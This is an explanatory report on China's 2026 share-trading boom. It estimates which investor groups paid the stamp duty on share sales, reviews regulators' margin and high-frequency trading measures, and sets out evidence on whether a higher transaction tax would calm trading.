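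Chinese AI shares nevertheless gained 65% in the half-year, according to *‘Big Short’ 2.0?* (Wu, 2026). Much of the difference between this gain and MSCI China's performance comes from Tencent and Alibaba, two of the index's heaviest companies. Each fell more than 29%, and together they lost $337 billion in value. Investors trade both mainly in Hong Kong and New York, so their fall did not affect mainland turnover. Goldman counts both as AI companies, so two of the largest shares on its list fell sharply while its figures showed an AI boom.

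MSCI China also held few of the mainland companies whose shares were rising. In August MSCI added 33 companies to the index. Of these, 31 were A-shares, most of them in chip equipment, chip materials and electronics manufacturing (China Economic Review, *MSCI adds AI, semiconductor stocks to China Index, removes solar names*, 2026). The additions took effect after trading closed on 31 August, so the index missed these companies' first-half gains.

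Gains on the mainland were uneven. ChiNext rose 36% in the first half, but the Shanghai Composite, which covers the whole Shanghai exchange, rose only 3.2%, according to Yicai. *Mainland China markets follow US in embracing tech stock dominance* (Zhang, 2026) found that technology made up 27% of the CSI 300 by July, twice as much as a year earlier. Banks, industry, consumer goods and other businesses still made up nearly three-quarters of the index.

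China also had no AI company large enough to drive a stock index by itself, the way the chip maker TSMC did in Taiwan. The ten largest Chinese companies' share of total market value fell from 26% to 19% in a year, according to Bloomberg data in *China, India see large companies lose market cap share* (2026).

Turnover can still set records in such a market. An investor who sold bank shares at a loss to buy shares in an optical-parts maker added to turnover twice, once with the sale and once with the purchase.

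## Who was trading, and who paid the tax?

Individuals probably paid more than half of the stamp duty on share sales in 2026, and traders who use computer programs may have paid about a third. Both figures are rough, and the two groups overlap because some individuals trade by program. The Ministry of Finance publishes only the total.

Every seller pays the same rate, so a group's share of the tax equals its share of all selling. Most published figures combine purchases and sales, but the two nearly match over several months. For example, the broker Guosen Securities estimated that insurers put almost 200 billion yuan into A-shares from January to May (陈, 2026, *前五月证券交易印花税高增长88.8%，是何原因收入创四年新高？*). That inflow was less than 0.1% of trading, because the duty for those months implies turnover of about 250 trillion yuan.

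The table shows the latest percentage found for each group and applies it to the 216 billion yuan of duty. The rows overlap and do not add up to 100%.

| Group | Share of A-share value | Share of trading | Duty at that share, billion yuan | Quality of the trading figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 30–39% | 60–70% | 130–151 | 2026, no source given |
| Quantitative traders | about 3% | 30–40% | 65–86 | 2026, no method given |
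| Margin trading | about 2.5% | about 10% | about 22 | Daily market data, December 2026 |
| Domestic institutions | 11% | 11% | no recent figure | Shanghai accounts, 2014–2015 |
| Foreign investors | about 3% | no figure | no figure | None |

### What frequent selling costs

An investor who sells a whole 100,000 yuan portfolio and reinvests the money in shares 20 times a year sells 2 million yuan of shares and pays 1,000 yuan in duty, or 1% of the portfolio. An investor who sells the same portfolio once pays 50 yuan, or 0.05%.

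Selling 20 times a year is plausible. Households on the Shanghai exchange turned over their holdings nearly 18 times a year during the bubble of 2014 and 2015, according to *Wealth Redistribution in Bubbles and Crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2018). At today's rate, that would cost them 0.9% of their holdings a year in duty. The average across all owners is much lower because the state and other large shareholders rarely sell. In the first half of 2026, turnover was about 2.4 times the value of all A-shares, so the duty for the half-year works out at 0.12% of that value.

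China also bars investors from selling shares on the day they buy them. A committee of the Asset Management Association of China, the fund industry's trade body, told Yicai in July that the rule applies to computer-driven funds too. A fund can therefore sell its whole portfolio at most once a day, so it pays at most 0.05% of the portfolio's value in duty each day, or about 12% over a year of about 240 trading days.

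The duty matters most to people who expect a small profit on each sale. It takes half the expected profit of a trader who expects to earn 0.1%, but only 1/400 of the expected profit of an investor who expects 20%.

### Individuals

The most reliable figures on individuals are more than ten years old. An and colleagues had records of every account on the Shanghai exchange and found that households made 87% of trades by value from July 2014 to December 2015, although they held only 25% of the shares. Companies and state bodies held 64% of the shares and made 2% of the trades.

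Households with the largest 0.5% of accounts, each worth more than 10 million yuan, made 23.0% of all trading on the exchange. Those with the smallest 85%, each worth less than 500,000 yuan, made 21.1%, so as a group they owed slightly less duty than the richest households.

The only estimate for 2026 puts individuals at 60% to 70% of daily trading. It comes from 虎嗅网's *幻方一个月跌22%，中国量化从“印钞机”到集体回撤* (2026), an article that first appeared on a WeChat account and gives no source. The share has plausibly fallen from 87%, because computer-driven funds have grown greatly since 2015, but the estimate is too loose to show by how much.

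Investors opened 17.3 million A-share accounts from January to May 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. But Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told 陈 that existing investors drove the rise in duty revenue by trading more often. 陈 supports this by noting that duty revenue grew by 88.8%, much faster than the number of new accounts. That comparison is weak because it leaves out how much the new account holders trade and how many accounts already existed.

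Guosen's estimates of new money give Tian's conclusion better support. Margin loans, mutual funds and insurers together brought in about 750 billion yuan in those five months, equal to 0.3% of turnover. The estimates leave out savers who bought shares directly with their own cash, but most of the trading must still have come from money already in the market.

### Quantitative funds and the 30% estimate

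Quantitative funds accounted for more than 30% of share trading and of the stamp duty, according to the September Cailian Press article on 新浪财经. At 30%, that would be about 65 billion of the 216 billion yuan in duty. The article attributes the figure to "relevant estimates" without saying who made them.

The earliest named source is a team at Nanjing University's business school. 21世纪经济报道's *2025年45家百亿量化私募全部赚钱，散户人均亏损超2万元* (2026) reported the team's findings on 12 July. The team estimated that privately offered quantitative funds held about 3% of tradable shares by value and accounted for 30% to 40% of daily trading, and more than half of trading in small companies. The newspaper attributes the fund data to an unnamed "third-party data platform".

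A day later the economist Ren Zeping used the same 30% to 40% in a social media post that 金融界 reported, and cited the Nanjing team's figures on profits and losses. Later in July a large quantitative firm gave Yicai its own estimate of about 30%. Yicai found that the industry had no agreed figure, because firms do not have the data to calculate one. In its interview, the Asset Management Association's committee explained quantitative trading at length but did not give its share of trading.

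These estimates are close to one another, but they may not be independent. One way to test them is to work out how fast the funds would have to trade. Thirty per cent of the 427 trillion yuan of turnover from January to August is 128 trillion. Estimates of the money in private quantitative funds vary:

- **1.8 trillion yuan** at the end of March, according to the Nanjing team.
- **2.3 trillion yuan** at the end of June for firms that manage at least 5 billion yuan each, up from 1.45 trillion six months earlier, according to an industry newsletter that Yicai cites.
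- **About 3 trillion yuan** by August, according to brokers and industry insiders whom China Securities Journal cites.

With 3 trillion yuan, the funds would have had to sell their entire holdings 43 times in 160 trading days, or about once every four days. With 1.8 trillion, it would be once every two or three days. That is possible despite the ban on same-day resale, but it is very fast for this industry. One large firm told Yicai that most funds trade at medium or low frequency and are slowing down.

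The estimate of 30% of turnover is more plausible if it covers everyone who trades by program, not just private funds. The association's committee said that foreign quantitative firms, brokers trading with their own money and some individuals also use programs. Mutual fund companies ran another 469 billion yuan in quantitative funds at the end of March. If the estimate includes all these traders, private funds would have paid only part of the 65 billion yuan of duty.

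The commonly cited figures for individuals and quantitative traders are also hard to reconcile. If individuals make 60% to 70% of trades and quantitative funds make 30% to 40%, the total is 90% to 110%, which leaves at most 10% for ordinary mutual funds, insurers and most foreign investors. Either one of the figures is too high, or some of the quantitative trading comes from individuals.

If private funds did pay 65 billion yuan in eight months, it would be a heavy cost, equal to 2.2% of the 3 trillion yuan they managed and a larger share of the smaller sums they managed earlier in the year. By comparison, 虎嗅网 reported that 1,236 funds that try to beat a share index did so by an average of only 3.11 percentage points in the first half, down from 14.17 a year earlier. The funds pay the duty out of their clients' money, which reduces the clients' returns.

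### Margin trading

Margin trading increases the duty because borrowers have more shares to sell. An investor who adds 100,000 yuan of borrowed money to 100,000 of their own pays 100 yuan when they sell everything. That is 0.1% of their own money, twice what they would pay without the loan.

The standard measure of this borrowing is the margin balance, which adds loans for buying shares to the value of shares that investors have borrowed to sell. Almost all of it is loans. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from *复盘2026年上半年两融市场* (王, 2026).

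| 2026 | Margin balance, trillion yuan |
|---|---|
| Start of January | 2.54 |
| End of February | 2.669 |
| End of March | 2.609 |
| End of April | 2.715 |
| End of May | above 2.9 |
| 23 June | above 3 for the first time |
| End of June | 2.997 |
| 10 November | 2.295 |
| 1 December | 2.217 |

The margin financing balance was 2.266 trillion yuan in November, according to 金融界's *融资余额22656.62亿元，较上一交易日减少13.69亿元* (2026), and 2.187 trillion yuan in December, according to 金融界's *融资余额21870.30亿元，较上一交易日增加155.13亿元* (2026). The balance fell by 26% between the end of June and 1 December.

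Margin lending had begun to recover by then. On 30 November, the day the exchanges reduced the deposit that borrowers must put up, margin loans grew by 57.3 billion yuan, the second-largest daily rise on record, according to 东方财富网's *融资余额单日大增572.65亿元，A股史上第二高！* (2026).

Margin trades made up 8.7% of turnover on 10 November and 10.4% on 1 December. BOFIT reported that their share was over 10% in 2025 and had not risen much, even though borrowing had increased. If margin investors also made about 10% of sales from January to August 2026, they paid roughly 22 billion yuan of the duty.

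Margin borrowing grew more slowly than trading. In May the average margin balance was 59% higher than a year earlier, while duty receipts were 146% higher. Loans therefore helped increase turnover, but investors must also have traded more often with each yuan.

Investors who borrowed to buy shares concentrated on AI hardware. In the first half, their borrowing, net of repayments, was 270 billion yuan for electronics shares and 71 billion for communications shares. Zhongji Innolight had the largest margin balance of any stock at the end of June, at 43.8 billion yuan. For car shares, investors repaid more than they borrowed.

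The number of people who could borrow also grew. Investors opened 961,000 margin accounts in the first half, bringing the total to 16.5 million. Most borrowers were not close to forced sales at the end of June. The assets in margin accounts averaged 296% of what their owners owed, and brokers usually set the warning line at around 140%. But some accounts could have been well below the average, which also falls when share prices do.

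### Domestic institutions and foreigners

Institutions that hold shares for years pay little duty for their size. In 2014 and 2015, institutions held 11% of Shanghai shares by value and made 11% of trades. These totals include mutual funds, which held about 3% of shares and made slightly less than 3% of trades. The percentages have probably changed, because quantitative funds count as institutions and have since grown much larger.

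Long-term investors pay little duty. Insurers, for example, put almost 200 billion yuan into shares in early 2026. If they sold all those shares once, they would owe about 100 million yuan, less than a tenth of what the whole market paid on an average trading day.

Foreign investors held 3.54 trillion yuan of mainland shares in September 2025, about 3% of the market's value, according to BOFIT. Trading through Stock Connect grew strongly that year, but the exchanges no longer publish separate figures for purchases and sales. If foreigners sold as often as the average shareholder, they paid about 6.5 billion yuan of duty from January to August 2026. They probably paid more, because foreign investors include quantitative firms and few are controlling shareholders who never sell.

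### Brokers' commissions and profits

Investors also pay their brokers a commission on both purchases and sales. At 0.025% each way, the commission on buying and then selling the same value of shares totals 0.05%, the same as the duty. An investor whose broker charges a lower rate pays more in duty than in commission.

The same trading helped raise brokers' profits. *China's Listed Brokers Post Average 49% Jump in First-Half Profit* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the 42 brokers listed on the mainland earned a combined 155.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 49%. The treasury collected 154.9 billion yuan in stamp duty over the same six months.

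Commissions explain only part of the rise in profits. An analyst at Soochow Securities told Zhou that the main causes were wealth management, investment banking and investments in technology companies, and Caixin's *Listed China Brokerages’ Profits Surge Nearly 50% on Tech Rally* (2026) also credits technology investments. Brokers' revenue rose 44%, less than half the 96% rise in market turnover.

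East Money, which serves many individual investors, was more closely tied to the trading boom. Caixin reported that its customers made more than 8% of all trades in the first half and that its profit rose 45%. If those customers also accounted for 8% of share sales, they would have paid about 12 billion yuan in duty.

### Who gained and lost in the bubble of 2014 and 2015

Trading can cost investors far more than the tax on it. The best evidence is a 2022 study by An and colleagues in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*. It covers about 40 million accounts over a period in which the Shanghai Composite rose more than 150% and then fell 40%.

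The researchers divided household accounts into four groups by their value before the boom. For each group and each stock, they calculated how much the group bought or sold each day, then multiplied that amount by the stock's later return, up to the end of 2015. A group that bought 100 yuan of a stock before it fell 40% lost 40 yuan, and one that sold 100 yuan of a stock before it doubled was counted as losing 100 yuan, because it missed the gain. The results therefore compare what each group earned with what it would have earned by keeping its original shares.

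| Account value, yuan | Share of household accounts | Gain or loss from trading, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500,000 | 85% | −250 |
| 500,000 to 3 million | 12.5% | −42 |
| 3 million to 10 million | 2% | +44 |
| Above 10 million | 0.5% | +254 |

The smallest accounts lost 28% of their initial 880 billion yuan in shares, and the largest gained 31% on 808 billion. About 100 billion yuan of the transfer came from when investors moved into and out of the market. The largest accounts bought a net 709 billion yuan of shares by the peak in June 2015, then sold 473 billion by the end of the year. The smallest sold during the rise and bought a little during the fall. The other 150 billion came from which stocks investors chose. Shares that small investors bought tended to do worse the following week, while those the richest bought tended to do better.

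In the calmer market before July 2014, the largest accounts gained only 1% to 3% from trading in any 18-month period. The researchers conclude that differences in skill, and perhaps in access to money, matter much more when prices swing widely and people trade heavily.

Stamp duty did little to cause the gap. Large and small accounts traded about the same amount relative to their size, so they faced similar costs. The calculation also does not subtract duty or commissions. Selling 880 billion yuan of shares 18 times a year for 18 months would cost about 12 billion yuan in duty at today's rate, a twentieth of what the smallest accounts lost.

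The study gives good reason to expect that small investors did badly from frequent trading in 2026, another year of wide price swings and record turnover. It cannot show how much they lost or to whom. Its trading records don't show margin loans or cover the Shenzhen exchange, which includes ChiNext and lists many leading AI shares. Households as a whole roughly broke even in 2014 and 2015, so the money moved mainly from small accounts to large ones. Quantitative funds were too small then to study separately, and they could have changed that pattern by 2026.

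No comparable study of accounts in 2026 had appeared by early December. The closest evidence is the Nanjing team's figures for 2025, when 45 large quantitative firms made an average return of 37.6% and individuals lost an average of 21,000 yuan each. The team draws the loss figure from what it calls incomplete statistics, and it is hard to reconcile with an 18% rise in the CSI 300 that year. If it applied to 100 million people, they would have lost 2.1 trillion yuan in total. Larger quantitative firms managed 1.45 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, and a 37.6% return on all of it would be about 550 billion yuan, so their gains could account for only about a quarter of such a loss.

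Quantitative funds did not always make money either. Several funds run by High-Flyer, one of China's best-known quantitative firms, lost more than 20% in July 2026, when technology shares fell sharply, according to China Securities Journal. Managers told the newspaper that many funds had bought heavily into technology to raise their returns in the first half of the year, then lost those gains in July.

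## What did regulators do, and would a higher tax have calmed trading?

Regulators worked to slow the market in January 2026 and to support it from July. They did not change the stamp duty either time, relying instead on limits on borrowing, restrictions on high-speed trading and the holdings of state funds. Earlier changes to the duty suggest that a higher rate would have reduced trading, but it is much less certain that it would have made prices steadier.

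### A lower limit on borrowing

On 14 January the three mainland exchanges announced that they would raise the minimum margin ratio from 80% to 100%. The ratio is the collateral an investor must put up, divided by the loan:

largest loan = collateral ÷ minimum margin ratio

| Investor with 100,000 yuan in cash | At 80% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loan, yuan | 125,000 | 100,000 |
| Shares the investor can buy, yuan | 225,000 | 200,000 |
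| Duty on selling all of them, yuan | 112.50 | 100 |

On 19 January, the exchanges raised the minimum margin ratio for new loans from 80% to 100%, restoring the level they had set in 2015 and lowered in 2023. The change cut the largest possible loan by a fifth and the investor's total buying power by 11%. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing Stock Exchanges Raise Minimum Margin Requirement* (2026), the aim was to reduce borrowing moderately while the market was active and money plentiful. Investors could keep and extend their existing loans on the old terms.

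Borrowing kept growing anyway until the end of June. By then, investors with margin accounts had on average almost 2 yuan of their own for each yuan borrowed. The new rule required only 1 yuan, so it could restrain the most indebted investors but not the average borrower.

### High-speed traders and their servers

Some quantitative traders depend on speed, so brokers used to place these clients' servers inside the exchanges' data centres, where market data arrived within microseconds (millionths of a second) and orders had only a short distance to travel. In January the securities regulator asked brokers to remove the servers, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *China curbs ‘flash boys’ access to exchange data, sources say* (2026).

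Asia Times (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Shanghai Futures Exchange, where investors trade contracts on commodities, had told brokers to move high-speed clients' servers by the end of February and other clients' servers by 30 April. Some futures exchanges also drew up plans to add a two-millisecond delay to connections from outside data centres. The affected firms reportedly included the American market makers Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Jump Trading.

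In July, the Asset Management Association's committee confirmed to Yicai that the stock exchanges had required brokers to move clients' servers out and to stop giving single clients their own order gateways.

The exchanges count an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day. The number of such accounts had already fallen by about a fifth in 2024, to about 1,600. According to the committee, most quantitative traders stay well below 300 a second even at their busiest, so the server rule affected a much smaller group than the quantitative traders who make 30% to 40% of trades.

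After the Shanghai exchange closed the local data connection inside its building in the summer, quantitative funds found a partial substitute by renting space in data centres nearby. The monthly rent for a standard server rack around the exchange's Jinqiao data centre rose from 7,000 to about 10,000 yuan, according to Zhou, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Server Rack Rents Near Shanghai Stock Exchange Surge*. *Brokers must shift HFT servers after China colocation ban* reported that futures brokers made the same move and expected little disruption. The rule probably narrowed the speed advantage without ending it. An industry insider told Zhou and colleagues that the strategies the rule hurt most account for a fairly modest amount of trading, so the effect on stamp duty was probably small.

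Critics of high-speed trading wanted stricter rules. In January, the economist Lin Yixiang, chairman of Tianxiang Investment Advisory, argued that the limit of 300 a second had no theoretical or practical basis, and that orders placed and withdrawn at that speed create false volume and distort prices. When technology shares fell sharply in July, many small investors blamed quantitative funds for selling all at once.

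The committee denied this. It said many quantitative firms had bought more than they sold on the worst days, and that private quantitative funds keep over 90% of their money in shares whether the market rises or falls. That is plausible for funds that mostly swap one share for another, but the committee speaks for the industry and relied on what leading brokers and quantitative firms told it. At least some funds had also lost heavily that month. On 14 November Wu Qing, the regulator's chairman, called for a study of fairer rules on quantitative trading, according to TMTPost's *吴清：研究评估量化、减持等制度的优化和公平合理的监管安排* (2026).

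Regulators also pursued individual offenders. In one week, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges each acted against hundreds of cases of abnormal trading, such as false orders and pushing up prices, according to Business Recorder. The regulator fined a well-known stock commentator 83 million yuan (about $12 million at the January 2026 exchange rate) for market manipulation and banned the commentator from trading for three years. The exchanges can also suspend trading in an account, but no figure is available for how many accounts they suspended during the boom.

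### State funds sold into the rally

The largest intervention in January came from Central Huijin Investment, a state fund that buys shares when the market is weak. It had built up large holdings in exchange-traded funds, which it cut in early 2026. The Star's *China US$68bil exit alters stock playbook* (2026) described the cut as the clearest sign yet that Beijing wanted to restrain the rally.

Estimates of the amount differ widely:

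- **About 360 billion yuan ($52 billion)** from nine large funds by 26 January, according to Cao (2026), in *Net Outlow From Broad-Based China ETFs Hits Over USD100 Billion*. This figure multiplies the fall in Huijin's disclosed holdings by average prices.
- **At least $123 billion**, or about 855 billion yuan, from all state funds in January, an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that The Edge Singapore carried.

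Morningstar's *China ETF Market Contracts While Hong Kong ETF Market Surges* reports that investors withdrew a net 787.5 billion yuan from mainland equity funds in the first quarter, a record outflow that it attributes mainly to Huijin. Bloomberg's estimate for January alone is higher than that total. Both figures can be right, because a state fund can also sell its units to another investor without taking money out of the equity fund.

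These sales raised almost no stamp duty. Fund units are exempt, although an exchange-traded fund or its dealers may have to sell shares when investors withdraw. If 855 billion yuan of shares had been sold as a result, the duty would have been about 430 million yuan, less than a third of what the market paid on an average day. The sales probably put more pressure on prices than that comparison suggests, because most turnover consists of investors swapping one share for another, whereas Huijin was taking out money that other investors had to supply.

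The Shanghai Composite fell 2.1% between midday on 14 January and the close on 16 January. Asia Times linked the fall to the action against high-speed trading, but the exchanges had announced the margin rule on 14 January too, and Huijin was selling that month, so the effects of the three cannot be separated.

### Support from July

Policy shifted when share prices began to fall. In July the central bank, Huijin and several other state investment companies acted together to steady the market, according to an interview with the economist Lian Ping on 东方财富网. Lian also suggested letting individuals sell shares on the day they buy them, to offset the advantages of quantitative funds. That would probably have increased trading, and therefore revenue from the duty.

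Most of the remaining steps came in November:

- **Early November:** The central bank provided more funding to help brokers, funds and insurers buy shares. It also cut the interest rate on loans for companies that buy back their own shares.
- **22 November:** The exchanges announced that the minimum margin ratio would return to 80% on 30 November. The Shenzhen exchange published draft rules for dealers who would continuously offer to buy and sell ChiNext shares.
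- **27 November:** The State Council asked companies for more dividends and share buybacks, and asked Huijin to play a stronger part in stabilising the market. More than 5,300 A-shares rose that day.

The first two items come from *China announces measures to steady stock market* and the third from *China cuts margin requirements for A shares*, both published by People's Daily Online in 2026.

An investor with 100,000 yuan could now borrow 125,000 again. This time brokers could also apply the new ratio to existing loans, so the loosening reached more borrowers than the tightening in January had. Shanghai Securities News estimated that the change could let investors borrow nearly 400 billion yuan more, about 100 billion from unused collateral and 300 billion from existing loans, according to People's Daily Online's *China cuts minimum stock margin requirement to 80%* (2026). The newspaper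 put unused collateral at 500 billion to 1 trillion yuan, which would support an extra 125 to 250 billion of loans, so its 100 billion estimate looks cautious. These figures show only what investors could borrow, and in the first half of the year most had borrowed far less than the rules allowed.

The exchanges also cut the fees brokers pay for trading connections and data centres, and extended earlier waivers for company listings and bond trades. The Shanghai exchange put the savings from its new cuts at 1.37 billion yuan and Shenzhen at 1.39 billion, according to Yicai. The stamp duty stayed at 0.05%, and neither the finance ministry nor the securities regulator appears to have published a proposal to change it in 2026.

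### Was it right to hold prices back?

Supporters of the January measures thought a slower rise would last longer. Jin Dalai, a researcher at the fund manager Golden Eagle, said regulators were managing the market's pace so that the rally could continue. Cao Liulong, an analyst at Western Securities, noted that daily turnover had surged to nearly 4 trillion yuan. Similar surges in March 2007 and April 2015 had led large numbers of new investors to open accounts, and both booms ended in crashes.

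The opposing view is that China lost investment by being cautious. In July, *A tale of two markets* (Wu, 2026) reported that Chinese savers increasingly wanted to own American shares through funds with permission to invest abroad. Some analysts blamed China's cautious financial policy for this and recommended "good bubbles" that would help companies grow. Xiao Geng, an economist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, said regulators should move from preventing risk to creating and preserving wealth.

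The January measures probably explain little of this. American shares were at record highs, which would have attracted Chinese savers whatever Beijing did, and official quotas limit how much money these funds can take abroad. Some of the money went into Hong Kong shares instead of American ones. In the first quarter, investors put more than 44 billion yuan into funds that track the Hang Seng Tech index, which is made up of technology companies listed in Hong Kong, most of them Chinese.

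The claim that the measures produced a slower, steadier rise has not held up well either. Daily turnover was back above 3 trillion yuan in May, and technology shares peaked in July and then fell sharply. The boom and the fall might have been larger without the measures, but there is no comparable market to test this against.

### Four changes in the tax since 2007

In May 2007 China tripled the stamp duty rate to cool a rally that was drawing in more than 300,000 new investors a day, according to Bloomberg's *China markets rally as authorities take steps to lift sentiment*. The government announced the rise around midnight, and the new rate applied when the market opened that morning. All three later changes were cuts, made to support a falling market. Until September 2008 buyers and sellers both paid, so the table shows the combined duty on buying and then selling shares.

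| In force from | Change | Duty on buying and selling | Shanghai Composite that day | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2007 | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.2% to 0.6% | −6.5% | 41% above its level before the rise by mid-October |
| 24 April 2008 | 0.3% to 0.1% | 0.6% to 0.2% | +9.3% | Down by more than half by early November |
| 19 September 2008 | Buyers exempt | 0.2% to 0.1% | +9.5% | Down 18% by early November |
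| 28 August 2023 | Sellers' rate halved | 0.1% to 0.05% | +1.1% | Down 13% by early February 2024 |

After each tax change, the market moved in the direction the government wanted on the first day, but the earlier trend soon resumed. After the 2007 increase, the index lost about 15% in four trading days but was setting new records again by August. After the April 2008 cut, the index halved, and it recovered only after the government announced a 4 trillion yuan spending programme in November. Bloomberg nevertheless credits the cut with starting a bull run that lasted into the next year.

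The tax cuts were only partly responsible for the first-day gains. When the government exempted buyers from the tax in September 2008, it also announced that Huijin would buy shares in three large state banks. On the day it announced the August 2023 tax cut, it also lowered the margin ratio, slowed new listings and restricted sales by large shareholders. The broker Huatai Securities thought the restriction on large shareholders' sales would help the market most.

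Investors had also become harder to impress by 2023. When China halved the duty that year, the CSI 300 opened 5.5% higher but closed up only 1.2% (Liao and Du, 2023, *Chinese Stock Indexes Gain After Country Halves Stamp Duty on Trading*). Kenny Wen, a strategist at the broker KGI, said the measures would help only in the short term because investors were still worried about property and the slowing economy (Choi, *China halves stamp duty on securities transactions*).

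The duty is now less able to slow trading than it was in 2007. The government could double today's rate to the 0.1% set in the Stamp Tax Law by withdrawing the 2023 notice, but it would have to change the law to go higher. The exchanges needed only the regulator's approval and five days to raise the margin ratio, and that rule affects only investors who borrow.

### Tobin's argument and the case against it

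The usual argument for such a tax comes from the American economist James Tobin. In *A Proposal for International Monetary Reform* (1978), Tobin suggested a small tax on every currency exchange, to "throw some sand in the wheels" of markets where money moved too easily. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes had made a similar case for taxing share trades.

The argument that a higher tax would calm trading has two steps. First, a tax on each trade costs short-term traders far more than long-term investors. At the 2007 rate, someone who bought and sold a whole portfolio every week for 50 weeks would have paid 30% of its value in duty, compared with 0.6% for someone who bought once and sold once. Second, short-term traders do more than others to push prices away from what companies are worth, because they try to guess what other traders will do next. If both are true, the tax mainly drives out the people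 who make prices unstable.

The second step is the disputed one. Some short-term traders steady the market by buying when a large sale has pushed a price too low and selling when it recovers. Their profit is often less than 0.1%, which a tax can wipe out. If they leave, fewer orders are waiting at each price. Suppose investors are ready to buy 1 million yuan of a share at 10.00 yuan and another million at 9.99. A sale of 1 million yuan does not move the price below 10.00. If half of the buyers at each price leave, the same sale pushes it down to 9.99. A tax can therefore reduce the number of trades but make each one move the price more.

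The tax can also send trading elsewhere. Sweden introduced a 1% tax on buying and selling shares in 1984 and doubled it in 1986. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market*, found that share prices did not become steadier. After the 1986 increase, 60% of trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares moved to London.

### Evidence from China's own tax increases

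China raised the duty from 0.3% to 0.5% for both buyers and sellers in May 1997. *Transaction Tax and Stock Market Behavior* (Baltagi, Li and Li, 2006) compared the Shanghai and Shenzhen markets before and after the increase and found that trading fell by a third. The tax had risen by two-thirds and the total cost of trading by about a third, so trading fell by about 0.5% for each 1% increase in the tax, or about 1% for each 1% increase in total cost.

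Prices became more volatile. The effects of past shocks also took longer to fade, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the market had become less efficient at absorbing news.

The weakness of this study is that the market changed in other ways at the same time. May 1997 was the peak of a boom, and in the same month the government barred state-owned and listed companies from speculating in shares. Either could have made prices jump, and the ban may also have contributed to the fall in trading.

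In *One Fundamental and Two Taxes*, Deng, Liu and Wei (2018) separated the effect of stamp duty from that of company news by studying Chinese companies with shares listed both on the mainland and in Hong Kong. Both kinds of share give a claim on the same profits, but capital controls kept the two groups of investors largely apart for most of the period studied. The mainland and Hong Kong also changed their stamp duties at different times. If the price of a company's mainland shares becomes steadier after a mainland tax rise and the price of its Hong Kong shares does not, news about the company cannot be the reason.

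This comparison links a higher duty to lower volatility on the mainland, the opposite of the 1997 result. But the calming effect was weaker where institutions made up more of the market, and could even reverse. This fits both sides of the argument about Tobin's tax. The tax removes mainly destabilising trades where most traders are inexperienced individuals, but removes more of the trades that correct mispricing where professionals dominate.

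The comparison makes this study the more convincing of the two on volatility. But it measures only what happens to the taxed shares, and in 2007 much of the speculation moved to a product the tax did not cover.

That product was the warrant, a certificate that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. A warrant to sell at 5 yuan is valuable if the share falls to 3, but worthless on its last day if the share trades at 20. Share prices had risen so much by 2007 that many warrants to sell were almost certain to expire worthless. Warrants carried no stamp duty and, unlike shares, could be sold on the day they were bought.

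*The Whack-a-Mole Game* (Cai, He, Jiang and Xiong, 2021) uses trading records from individual accounts to show that speculators moved from shares into warrants after the duty tripled on 30 May 2007. Trading and prices in warrants soared. Because the records show the same people trading in both markets, they link this surge to the tax more strongly than market totals could. *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (Pearson, Yang and Zhang, 2021) finds from brokerage records that the tax rise started the bubble, and that investors who made money on warrants then bought them again.

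Xiong and Yu (2011), in an earlier study also called *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, found that more than a dozen nearly worthless warrants changed hands over three times a day on average. The tax was meant to protect inexperienced investors from a bubble in shares, but some of them ended up in a worse bubble in warrants.

### What a higher duty could have done in 2026

Without changing the law, the government could at most have doubled the duty to 0.1%. If trading responded to the percentage change in the tax as it did in 1997, turnover would have fallen by half. That estimate is probably far too high, because the 1997 increase added 0.4 percentage points to the cost of buying and selling, while this one would have added only 0.05. If traders respond instead to the amount they pay, turnover would have fallen by about 4%.

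The effect on turnover would depend mostly on quantitative funds, because the duty most affects traders who expect a small profit on each sale. If quantitative traders make 30% to 40% of trades and had halved their trading, while everyone else traded as before, turnover would have fallen by 15% to 20%. Average daily turnover for January to August would then have been about 2.2 or 2.3 trillion yuan, still more than 40% above the same period of 2025.

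Share prices would probably have dropped too. At the first half's pace, a year's turnover would be almost five times the market's value, so an extra 0.05% tax on each sale would have cost shareholders about 0.24% of that value a year. For an investor who discounts future costs at 5% a year, a permanent cost of that size lowers the value of shares by just under 5%, or less if trading falls. The drop would happen once and would not make later price swings smaller.

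The effect on those swings is harder to predict. The study of dual-listed companies gives some reason to expect calmer prices, because individuals still make most trades on the mainland. But quantitative funds have grown since, so the effect would probably be smaller than in the years Deng and colleagues studied.

Speculators could also have avoided a higher duty. The last mainland warrants expired in 2011, but exchange-traded funds are exempt, and trading in stock funds had already more than doubled in the year to January 2026, to 243 billion yuan a day. A bubble like that of 2007 is less likely in these funds because large dealers can exchange fund units for the underlying shares, which keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings.

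## How much does the money matter to China's budget?

The duty on share sales supplied only 1.7% of China's tax revenue from January to August 2026, but it grew so fast that it accounted for 12% of the increase in that revenue. All of it goes to the central government, whereas the property slump has mainly reduced local governments' revenue.

### Share of revenue

China's main government budget, the general public budget, took in 15.66 trillion yuan from January to August, including 12.91 trillion in taxes, according to Ministry of Finance accounts reprinted by 凤凰网. The rest came from fees, fines and other non-tax income. Tax revenue a year earlier was 12.11 trillion yuan, according to Wang.

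| January to August 2026 | Calculation, billion yuan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty as a share of tax revenue | 216 ÷ 12,910 | 1.7% |
| Duty as a share of general public budget revenue | 216 ÷ 15,663 | 1.4% |
| Duty's share of the increase in tax revenue | 97 ÷ (12,910 − 12,110) | 12% |
| Growth in tax revenue without the duty | (12,910 − 216) ÷ (12,110 − 119) − 1 | 5.9% |

The government spent 18.15 trillion yuan from the same budget, or about 75 billion a day. Eight months of duty would pay for less than three days of that spending, or a little under a quarter of the 919 billion yuan spent on interest.

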